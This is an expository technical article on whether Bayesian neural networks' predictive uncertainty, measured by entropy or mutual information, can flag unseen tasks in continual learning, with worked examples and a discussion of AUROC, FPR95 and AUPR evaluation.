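# Bayesian predictive uncertainty as a signal of unseen tasks in continual learning

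## Continual learning, Bayesian networks and the idea of flagging new tasks

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, instead of a single value for each. This distribution can be used to estimate the uncertainty of every prediction. Since at least 2018, researchers have asked whether that uncertainty can separate tasks the model has already trained on (seen tasks) from tasks it has not (unseen tasks). A network that is reliably less certain about unseen tasks could flag a new task without anyone labelling it as new.

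### Continual learning and forgetting

Continual learning is needed when old data are no longer available or when retraining from scratch is too expensive. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, give the examples of a diagnostic system that one hospital develops on its own patients and a second hospital refines on different patients, without the first hospital's records leaving its premises, and a Mars rover that reaches looser soil but must still handle the earlier terrain. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, observe that companies tend to retrain an entire network periodically on all their data, despite the expense, because a quick update on only the new data does not work.

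Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and drastic loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the current data, and nothing in that procedure protects the values that suited earlier data. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the damage would be mild, since the many small changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that it was severe, even after a little training on the new data. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together during training, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

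### Split MNIST, Permuted MNIST and output heads

Much of the evidence on uncertainty in continual learning comes from two toy benchmarks. Both use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two classes each, usually 0 against 1, then 2 against 3, up to 8 against 9. Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but shuffles the pixels, applying the same random rearrangement to every image within a task and a different one for each task. The shuffled images look like noise to people, but a fully connected network can learn them about as easily as the originals because its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours.

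The difficulty of either benchmark depends on the network's last layer. A single-headed network has one set of outputs that all tasks share. A multi-headed network has a separate set for each task and needs the task's identity to select the right one. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) illustrates the difference with a learner that first trains on the digits 1 and 2 and later on 7 and 8. With one head for all four digits, the learner has to tell a 1 from a 7, though it never trained on the two together. With a head per task and the task's identity given, it only has to tell a 1 from a 2, or a 7 from an 8.

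Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, measured how much this matters on Split MNIST. They trained a network on the five tasks in turn, with no protection against forgetting:

| Output layer at test time | Trained in sequence | Trained on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| One head per task, task identity given | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| One head with two outputs that every task reuses | 60.13% | 98.59% |
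| One head with ten outputs, one per digit | 19.89% | 98.17% |

Guessing would score about 50% in the upper two rows, so 60.13% is poor. The 19.89% is close to the one fifth a network would score by getting the last pair of digits right and everything else wrong. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 99.06% with a head per task and 20.64% with ten shared outputs. A multi-headed result can therefore hide almost total forgetting of how the tasks relate to one another, and any claim about uncertainty also needs to be checked for which head produced it.

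### What a Bayesian neural network computes

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, although many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well while giving different answers on other inputs. The Bayesian approach keeps all of these settings and counts each in proportion to its plausibility.

It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the weights $\theta$ before any data arrive. A common choice is a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights in the light of the data:

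$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

To classify a new input $x$, the network should average the predictions of all weight settings, each counted according to the posterior. In practice a program draws a limited number $M$ of weight settings and averages over those:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\theta_m)$$

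Each draw $\theta_m$ is a complete network. The program runs $x$ through each one, records the class probabilities, and averages them. The uncertainty-estimation package *probly* (2026) uses 100 draws in its benchmark. In *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) say the main purpose of this sampling is to get a better idea of the uncertainty, with higher accuracy as a possible bonus. The more the sampled networks disagree, the higher the uncertainty. Researchers condense the sampled predictions into one number per input, most often their entropy or mutual information.

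The obstacle is the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which runs over every possible setting of the weights. The network used for Split MNIST in *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) is small by modern standards, with two hidden layers of 256 units, but it still has roughly 270,000 weights. The integral has no exact formula for a neural network, and there are too many combinations of weights for any computer to work through. Practitioners therefore replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution, called an approximate posterior.

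Variational inference is the most important approach for continual learning. It picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the true posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, made this practical with a method that learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight by the same gradient steps as ordinary training, which only doubles the number of parameters to learn. However, the approximation treats the weights as independent, which they are not. A bell-shaped distribution that also tracked how every pair of weights varies together would need about 36 billion numbers for the small Split MNIST network.

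Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe two alternatives. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that get closer to the exact posterior but needs a great deal of computation. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around one trained setting of the weights, using the curvature of the loss. They also point to studies that computed a reference posterior at much greater computational effort and found that simpler approximations often differ from it substantially. A network that uses an approximate Bayesian method may therefore produce uncertainties that the exact calculation would not support.

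### One task's posterior as the next task's prior

Bayes' rule is unusually well suited to data that arrive in instalments. Write $D_t$ for the data of task $t$ and $D_{1:t}$ for the data of all tasks up to it. Then

$$p(\theta\mid D_{1:t})\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid D_{1:t-1})\;p(D_t\mid\theta)$$

The posterior after the earlier tasks serves as the prior for the new one. The learner multiplies it by the likelihood of the new data, rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, and can then discard the new data too. The resulting posterior is proportional to the original prior times one likelihood per task, and the order of the factors makes no difference. In theory, an exact Bayesian learner that met the tasks one at a time would therefore forget nothing, because it would end with the same posterior as one that saw all the data together.

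Nguyen and colleagues explain the effect on individual weights. When earlier tasks depend strongly on a weight, its distribution is narrow and new data change it little. Weights that earlier tasks constrained only weakly remain free to change.

With an approximate posterior the recursion becomes

$$q_0(\theta)=p(\theta),\qquad q_t(\theta)=\mathrm{proj}\big(q_{t-1}(\theta)\,p(D_t\mid\theta)\big)$$

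where "proj" stands for replacing the result with the nearest member of the simple family. Every projection loses a little, and the next task builds on what is left. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged the worry that such errors might pile up until the network forgets old tasks. Their method, variational continual learning (VCL), nevertheless relies on this recursion in its basic form, whereas variational generative replay (VGR) retrains on generated examples of the old tasks.

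### The hypothesis

Farquhar and Gal expect a good continual learning model to be more certain on tasks it has seen than on tasks it has not. Training data rule out weight settings that don't give roughly the right answers on the training tasks, so networks sampled from the remaining settings make similar predictions on those tasks. Their predictions can differ on other tasks, where the training data have not constrained them. Disagreement among the sampled networks would then mark an input as coming from a task the network has not yet learned.

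If you put a handful of dots on the left half of a sheet of paper and draw twenty smooth curves across the sheet, each passing close to every dot, the curves will nearly overlap around the dots and spread apart on the empty right half. The width of the spread represents the uncertainty. A new task adds dots on the right, which brings the curves together there. With forgetting, the curves on the left would begin to drift apart again, as if someone had erased the old dots.

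D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use a similar picture and state the condition exactly: the hypotheses the posterior retains must agree on inputs like the training data and disagree on others. This condition holds for certain Bayesian models, but they doubt that it holds in general for neural networks, even with exact inference.

The choice of benchmark also affects how easy the hypothesis is to confirm. Farquhar and Gal trained a network on one task, then measured the average entropy of its predictions early in training on a second task. Zero entropy would mean complete confidence in a single class. The average was 0.453 when the second task was a pixel-shuffled copy of the first, as in Permuted MNIST, and 0.003 when the first task was the digits 0 to 4 and the second was 5 to 9. Because training on the second task had already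 begun, neither figure measures uncertainty on a completely unseen task. Still, the gap is more than a hundredfold, and their explanation is plausible: a shuffled digit resembles nothing the network has seen, while a 7 can look a good deal like a 1. They compare Permuted MNIST to a rover whose sensors have all been randomly rewired. By 2022, the field had largely dropped the benchmark as too artificial, according to van de Ven and colleagues. High uncertainty on shuffled digits is weak evidence for how the signal would behave on new tasks that resemble old ones.

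Multi-headed networks have a different problem. In VCL, the weights of a task's head stay at the prior until that task arrives. If an experimenter evaluates an unseen task through its own untrained head, the sampled heads are little more than random draws, so their predictions will tend to disagree whatever the image shows. The test then detects only that the head is untrained, which the experimenter already knows.

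### Three uses of the signal

The most direct use of predictive uncertainty is to refuse an unfamiliar input. A classifier has no output for "none of these", so it assigns an input from an unseen task to one of the existing classes, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) illustrates. With an uncertainty threshold, the system instead declines to answer or passes the case to a person when the input's score is too high. The new input's score should be compared with the scores the current network gives to inputs from all the seen tasks, so the threshold has to be above the scores of the oldest task as well as the latest. This is difficult to ensure when the old data are gone, because nobody can rescore them with the current network. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, name this lack of access to past data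 as a central difficulty and note that standard confidence scores tend to degrade under it.

A system can also use uncertainty during training to detect that the incoming data have switched to another task. Many continual learning methods have to do something at each task boundary, such as saving a copy of the model, but the boundaries in a real data stream may not be marked. Farquhar and Gal propose measuring the uncertainty on the incoming data before each pass of training and comparing it with a running average of recent values. A sharp rise indicates a new task. Because the average covers many examples, the method can tolerate quite noisy scores for individual images. It depends little on old tasks, so a network that has become uncertain about tasks it learned long ago might still detect every switch. However, the rise is brief because training on the new task soon lowers the uncertainty,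 and it may never appear if one task changes gradually into the next.

A multi-headed network that receives an image without a task label has to infer which learned task it belongs to, and so which head to use. One option is to try every head and keep the most certain. Only the order of the uncertainty scores matters, so raising them all by the same amount would change nothing. But if one head is generally more uncertain than the others, perhaps because its task is harder, some images from its task will be assigned to other heads. An image from an unseen task will still be assigned to whichever head is least uncertain, unless the system has already rejected it. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report that when a network learns new classes in sequence, inferring the task is often harder than telling apart the classes within a task.

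## Computing an uncertainty score from a Bayesian network

Rejecting an unfamiliar input, detecting a task switch and choosing an output head all depend on reducing the sampled predictions to a single score. The formula for this score matters because two inputs can score the same under one formula and very differently under another.

### From an input to a score

Suppose the input $x$ is an image and the network has to choose among $K$ classes. Each of the $M$ sampled networks produces one raw value per class, $f_k(x,\theta_m)$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these values into probabilities $p_m(k)$ that sum to one, and $\bar p(k)$ is their average over the samples:

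$$p_m(k)=\frac{e^{f_k(x,\theta_m)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x,\theta_m)}},\qquad \bar p(k)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(k)$$

The simplest score is one minus the maximum class probability, $1-\max_k\bar p(k)$. It does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, so with three classes, the averaged predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both score 0.5.

Predictive entropy takes every class into account:

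$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p(k)\ln\bar p(k)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The maximum is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. These values are in nats, the unit for entropy computed with the natural logarithm. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, each worth 0.693 nats. The two three-class averages above have entropies of 0.693 and 1.040, so entropy does separate them.

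Both scores use only the averaged prediction, which hides whether the individual networks were undecided or contradicted one another. Expected entropy reverses the order of the steps, taking the entropy of each sampled prediction first and the average afterwards. Mutual information is the gap between the two entropies:

$$\bar H=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad I=H(\bar p)-\bar H=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$$

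The last expression is the average KL divergence of the sampled predictions from their mean. It is zero exactly when all the samples give the same probabilities. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the amount by which knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

A more direct way to measure disagreement is the spread of the sampled function values, meaning their standard deviation:

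$$s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f(x,\theta_m)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}$$

D'Angelo and Henning use it for regression, where the network predicts a quantity instead of a class. For classification, one can apply the same formula to the sampled probabilities of a class. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the corresponding decomposition, in which the variance of a yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts much as entropy does:

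$$\bar p(k)\big(1-\bar p(k)\big)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(k)\big(1-p_m(k)\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(k)-\bar p(k)\big)^2$$

The last term is the squared spread. All these scores come from the same $M$ sampled networks, so computing several takes almost no extra compute. Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that put a distribution directly over functions, also allow a score based on the distance between the posterior and the prior.

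### A worked example with two classes

As an example, suppose a network has two classes and two weight samples. "99/1" means that a sample gives the first class a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01.

| Sampled predictions | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | One minus maximum probability | Spread of first-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
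| 99/1 and 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 90/10 and 60/40 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 99/1 and 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

For the contradictory pair, the average prediction is 50/50, so the predictive entropy is $\ln 2=0.693$. Each sample has an entropy of $-0.99\ln 0.99-0.01\ln 0.01=0.056$. The mutual information is therefore $0.693-0.056=0.637$ nats.

Two samples that both predict 50/50 have the same predictive entropy as two that confidently predict opposite classes, but the 50/50 pair has zero mutual information. The 90/10 and 60/40 pair has fairly high entropy but low mutual information, because both samples favour the same class and differ only in how strongly.

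### Ambiguous inputs and new inputs

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and remains however much the network learns. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be very unsure of that estimate because they have too little data.

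D'Angelo and Henning point out that predictive entropy cannot distinguish ambiguous inputs from inputs outside the training distribution. A sloppy digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high entropy even if the network has trained on thousands of 1s and 7s, so a detector that flags high entropy would report this digit as a new task.

Measuring disagreement between the sampled networks is meant to avoid this mistake. If the training data contain many images of this kind, some labelled 1 and others 7, any network that fits them well has to give probabilities near 50/50. The sampled networks then make similar predictions for an ambiguous image, and mutual information stays low. Their predictions can still differ on an image from an unseen task, so mutual information can be high.

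However, the samples can also agree on a new image. If both give 99/1, its entropy is only 0.056 and its mutual information is zero, the same scores as for an easy image from a familiar task. The formulas above use only the network's outputs, not the image's distance from the training data, so they can't flag a new image on which the samples confidently agree. D'Angelo and Henning show how this can happen even with exact inference. If a model class contains just two functions, which differ everywhere, and the training data identify the correct one, the posterior rules out the other. No uncertainty about the function then remains on any input, even an unfamiliar one.

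Mutual information can also miss a new input that entropy would catch. If every sampled network gives an unfamiliar image probabilities near 50/50, entropy is near its maximum but mutual information is close to zero. Mutual information is the better score only if the sampled networks make conflicting predictions on new inputs.

### The error from using few samples

An average over $M$ samples approximates the average over the whole approximate posterior. The resulting estimate of expected entropy has no systematic error, but the estimates of predictive entropy and mutual information tend to be too low when there are few samples. With a single sample, the estimate of mutual information is always zero.

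If half of the posterior gives 99/1 and the other half 1/99, two random draws come from the same half 50% of the time. In those cases the computed mutual information is zero instead of 0.637, so the average over many pairs of draws is 0.318, half the correct value. When sampled predictions differ only slightly, $M$ draws recover on average about $(M-1)/M$ of the mutual information, or 90% with ten draws and 99% with 100. A threshold set with ten draws is therefore slightly too low for scores computed with 100.

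If the shortfall were the same proportion for every input, it would not change their ranking, so it would not affect the AUROC, the probability that a random unseen-task input scores higher than a random seen-task input. Random variation between draws does affect the AUROC, and the problem is worst when only a small part of the posterior disagrees with the rest. If 5% of the weight settings disagree, ten draws miss all of them 60% of the time, and 100 draws miss all of them 0.6% of the time.

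Deep ensembles, which are sets of networks trained separately from different random starting weights, usually have only five to ten members because training takes so much computation. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) expect such small sets to miss low-probability predictions systematically and so distort the epistemic estimate in particular, although the overall patterns in their experiments changed little with ensemble size. A variational network can produce many more samples from a single training run, and Raina and Schmah (2025) used 500 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. More samples bring the score closer to its value under the approximate posterior, but they cannot correct errors in the approximate posterior itself.

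### The dispute over mutual information

The standard interpretation treats expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still uses the same formulas. But researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025) lists several meanings, including the number of models that fit the data, the disagreement among those models, and the distance from the training examples. If all the samples give 99/1 on a new input, the input is uncertain by distance but not by disagreement.

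Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. They consider a learner that finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible for a class, a common way to represent knowing nothing. Its predictive entropy is 0.693 nats and its expected entropy is 0.5, which leaves 0.193 for mutual information. A learner that has narrowed the probability down to either 0 or 1, with both equally likely, has the maximum mutual information of 0.693, although it arguably knows more.

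This could rank inputs in the wrong order. If a network's sampled probabilities were widely scattered on an unseen task but confidently contradictory on some images from a seen task, the seen images would have the higher mutual information. However, a detector doesn't need the score to peak under complete ignorance. With ten classes, treating every possible set of class probabilities as equally plausible gives a mutual information of 0.374 nats. This is much smaller than the predictive entropy of 2.303 nats, but far above zero, the score when the samples agree.

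Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when the plausible probabilities shift without spreading out. Mutual information is 0.027 nats when the probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.030 nats when they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Their paper reports a larger difference, but these are the values the formula gives. A difference this small would rarely matter for detecting new tasks.

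They also claim that mutual information can fail to grow when predictions spread further apart around the same average, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* repeats the claim. It is mistaken. Predictive entropy depends only on the average, so it stays the same. Expected entropy cannot rise, because entropy is a concave function, and so mutual information cannot fall. The example that Wimmer and colleagues offer compares distributions with different averages, 0.70 and 0.50. An approximation in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) makes the relationship easy to see:

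$$I\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(k)]}{2\,\bar p(k)}$$

With the averages fixed, a larger variance always gives a higher score.

Their experiments also show that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends heavily on the approximation method. The researchers trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes that were closer and closer to squares. These shapes are ambiguous, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise. It did with a deep ensemble of ten networks, but with a Laplace approximation most of the added uncertainty was epistemic. A detector based on the Laplace network's mutual information could therefore flag ambiguous rectangles as a new class, an error that mutual information is supposed to prevent. Random polygons, which were a new class, increased uncertainty under both methods, almost entirely in the epistemic part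 for the Laplace network and in both parts for the ensemble.

The aleatoric estimate also tended to fall as the training set grew, even though the images were just as ambiguous. Expected entropy is an average over the networks that currently seem plausible, so it depends on what the model has learned as well as on the data. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise warns that a low aleatoric estimate does not make it certain that the data are free of noise.

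Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, based on the model's own beliefs about future data. For the learner that finds every class probability equally plausible, the estimate is 0.193 nats. Unlimited data would actually remove all 0.693 nats of its uncertainty if the true probability is 1, and none if it is 0.5. In simulations with models simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, they found that the estimate could be poor with little data and improved as data accumulated. Mutual information was a better estimate of how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation. They suggest that this is why it works well for choosing which examples to label next, where it beat predictive entropy in their comparison.

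Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, defend mutual information by deriving it from a loss function. They draw labels from the sampled networks and measure, with the logarithmic loss, how implausible those labels are under the true class probabilities $p^{*}$. The expected loss splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p^{*})+I+\bar H$$

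In this account, mutual information measures how far the sampled predictions lie from their average, not how many different probabilities seem plausible. Two opposite, certain predictions lie as far from their average as possible, so they should score higher than evenly scattered ones. Logarithmic loss is also more sensitive to differences near 0 and 1 than near 0.5, so shifting the plausible range changes the score. Squared loss instead gives a variance score, which does not change under such shifts. Alamri and colleagues therefore attribute the supposed defects to the choice of loss. This explains the formula's behaviour, but it does not make mutual information a measure of ignorance in Wimmer and colleagues' sense.

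The $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p^{*})$ term measures the error when samples agree on a wrong answer. If both samples give 99/1 and the true probabilities are 1/99, this term is 4.50 nats, while mutual information and expected entropy together come to 0.056. The network cannot compute the term from its sampled predictions alone, because that also requires the true probabilities. Alamri and colleagues regard the term as a comparison with reality, not as part of the model's uncertainty. They contrast this view with a 2026 position paper by Jimenez, Juergens and Waegeman, who count such bias as epistemic uncertainty that current methods fail to capture.

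Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the mutual information and the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove. The proof uses two kinds of input. Training covers only one kind, whose labels are coin flips. Inputs of the other kind all share one label, set by a hidden bit that the coin flips give no information about. The mutual information for that label stays at 0.693 nats however many coin flips the learner sees, but a single labelled example of the other kind reduces it to zero. In a noisier version, where 1% of those labels are wrong, the mutual information starts at 0.637 nats, and three labelled examples bring it below 0.008 on average.

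This is a problem for the textbook definition but useful for flagging new tasks. More practice on old tasks should leave the uncertainty about an unrelated new task intact, and training on the new task should remove it. For ensembles, however, Young shows that when training leads all the networks to the same predictor, their disagreement disappears even though the true mutual information stays positive. In one experiment, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true mutual information did not change. When the networks instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement reflects their random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. These proofs concern ensembles and do not show that variational networks fail in the same way.

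Direct comparisons do not consistently favour mutual information either. Raina and Schmah trained Bayesian networks on 5,000 MNIST digits and tested how well they detected images from four other collections. Predictive entropy reached AUROCs of 0.932 to 0.999, and mutual information 0.929 to 0.995. When they trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of ten classes of objects and animals, entropy reached 0.834 to 0.969 and mutual information only 0.564 to 0.790, possibly because they built this network around pretrained weights, which may have made its samples' predictions too similar. Mutual information was clearly better in one case, detecting Japanese characters after training on just 500 digits, with an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.753 for entropy. On CIFAR-10, a simpler score did better than both, reaching 0.848 to 0.976. They averaged the logits over the samples and took the largest, with low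 values indicating an unfamiliar image.

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* also reports that epistemic measures have limitations on out-of-distribution data, and that the best measure depends on the conditions. In continual learning, Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021) attribute the limits of uncertainty-based task inference to the combination of approximation method, architecture, prior and uncertainty measure (*Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning*).

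## Measuring the gap between seen and unseen tasks

Whether a network appears less certain about unseen tasks depends partly on which images the experimenter compares, at which stage of training, and how they reduce thousands of scores to one number. These choices can make the same network look like a perfect detector of unseen tasks or a mediocre one.

### The table of checkpoints and tasks

Farquhar and Gal provide the basic protocol. After training on each task, they measure the network's uncertainty on data from every task, including those it has not trained on yet. The results form a table with one row per checkpoint (the network's state after a given task) and one column per task. With five tasks, the table has 25 cells, 15 for seen tasks and 10 for unseen ones. The last row has no unseen tasks, so only the first four rows allow a comparison between seen and unseen tasks.

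The table below uses invented numbers for three tasks. Each cell gives the average mutual information in nats and, in brackets, the same value divided by the largest in its row. Italics mark unseen tasks.

| Checkpoint | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.002 (0.50) | *0.004 (1)* | *0.004 (1)* |
| After task 2 | 0.2 (0.50) | 0.1 (0.25) | *0.4 (1)* |
| After task 3 | 0.3 (1) | 0.2 (0.67) | 0.1 (0.33) |

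Each row compares the tasks at one point in training, and unseen tasks score higher than seen ones in both rows that include unseen tasks. The columns follow one task through training and are harder to interpret. The raw average for task 2 rises from 0.004 to 0.1 just as the network learns it, because the scores of all three tasks went up between the two checkpoints. Ratios remove this shared change. Task 3 scores twice as high as task 1 in both of the first two rows, although the difference between their scores grows from 0.002 to 0.2.

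Farquhar and Gal plot each score divided by the highest score at that checkpoint, so the most uncertain task always gets a 1. This makes the checkpoints easy to compare, but readers can't tell from the plot whether one threshold would work for all of them. For example, if two tasks score 0.002 and 0.004 after task 1, and 0.2 and 0.4 after task 2, both pairs become 0.5 and 1. A threshold of 0.003 would separate the first pair but flag both tasks in the second, seen or unseen, while a threshold of 0.3 would separate the second pair but flag neither task in the first.

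A threshold of 0.75 on the divided scores would work at both checkpoints, but a deployed system could not apply it, because the divisor in those rows is the average score of an unseen task, whose data the system doesn't have yet. In the last row, all three tasks have been seen, and one of them must score 1 even if the network is very certain about all three, so the same threshold would raise a false alarm.

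Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning using a Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary of Weight Factors*, instead plot raw predictive entropy in nats for all five Split MNIST test sets after each task, using 100 weight samples. These values are not directly comparable across checkpoints, because the maximum entropy rises from 0.693 nats after the first task, when the network classifies among two classes, to 2.303 nats after the last, when it classifies among ten. A score of 0.6 is close to the maximum at the first checkpoint and about a quarter of it at the last.

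### ROC curves and AUROC

Averages do not show how much the scores of individual images overlap. Suppose four images from seen tasks score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four from unseen tasks score 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The detector flags every image whose score reaches a threshold:

| Threshold | Unseen images flagged | Seen images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
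| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A threshold that catches every unseen image also flags half of the seen ones, and one that flags no seen images misses half of the unseen ones.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for all thresholds. It plots the share of unseen images flagged, called the true positive rate, against the share of seen images flagged, called the false positive rate. The AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the share of seen–unseen pairs in which the unseen image has the higher score, with ties counting half:

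$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_s n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_u}\Big(\mathbf{1}[u_j>s_i]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[u_j=s_i]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ are the $n_s$ seen scores and $u_j$ are the $n_u$ unseen scores. In the example, the unseen image with a score of 0.25 scores higher than two of the four seen images, the one with 0.5 scores higher than three, and the other two score higher than all four. That makes 13 of 16 pairs, an AUROC of about 0.81. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

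A score with a high AUROC can still make many errors at the threshold a system uses. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) compares scores from Bayesian neural networks trained on MNIST and tested on detecting characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Mutual information had an AUROC of 96.0%, against 99.4% for the best of three new scores. At a fixed 95% threshold, the miss rate was 18.5% for mutual information and 1.3% for the new score. The paper links the difference to a long tail in the distribution of mutual information, which hurts detection most at extreme thresholds.

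### FPR95 and its two meanings

The most common measure at a single threshold is FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. If unseen images count as positive, FPR95 is the share of seen images that the detector flags as unseen when it catches 95% of the unseen ones. If seen images count as positive, it is the share of unseen images that the detector accepts as seen when it accepts 95% of the seen ones.

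Papers differ on whether unseen or seen inputs count as positive. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) and *Not Just How Much, But Where* treat unseen inputs as positive when defining AUROC, while *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) treats seen inputs as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found the same split across the literature, and some papers that never specified their choice. The choice doesn't affect AUROC as long as the direction of the score is reversed with it, but it does change what FPR95 measures.

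In the example above, both versions give 50%. If the seen image that scored 0.6 had scored 0.95, the first version would still give 50%, because catching all four unseen images would again flag two seen ones. The second version would give 100%, because a threshold high enough to accept that image would also accept every unseen image. FPR95 values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same version.

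### Precision, AUPR and rare unseen inputs

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how many seen and unseen images the test contains. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, does. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that come from unseen tasks, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unseen inputs and wrongly flags 10% of seen ones. If half of all inputs are unseen, 90% of its alarms are correct. If 1% are unseen, 10,000 inputs include 100 unseen ones, of which it catches 90, and 9,900 seen ones, of which it flags 990. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are correct, or about 8%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

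The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) takes this into account. The curve shows the precision at each level of recall, another name for the true positive rate. A common way to estimate the area is to lower the threshold step by step, note the precision each time the detector catches another unseen image, and average these values. In the example, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, so the AUPR is 0.85. With ten seen images at each of the four seen scores instead of one, the last two precisions would fall to 3/13 and 4/24 and the AUPR to 0.60, while the AUROC would still be 0.81.

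AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. Researchers often report both AUPR-in, which treats seen images as positive, and AUPR-out, which treats unseen images as positive. With the tenfold increase in seen images, AUPR-in rises from 0.85 to 0.98, while AUPR-out falls. AUPR-out is the relevant measure for detecting rare new inputs.

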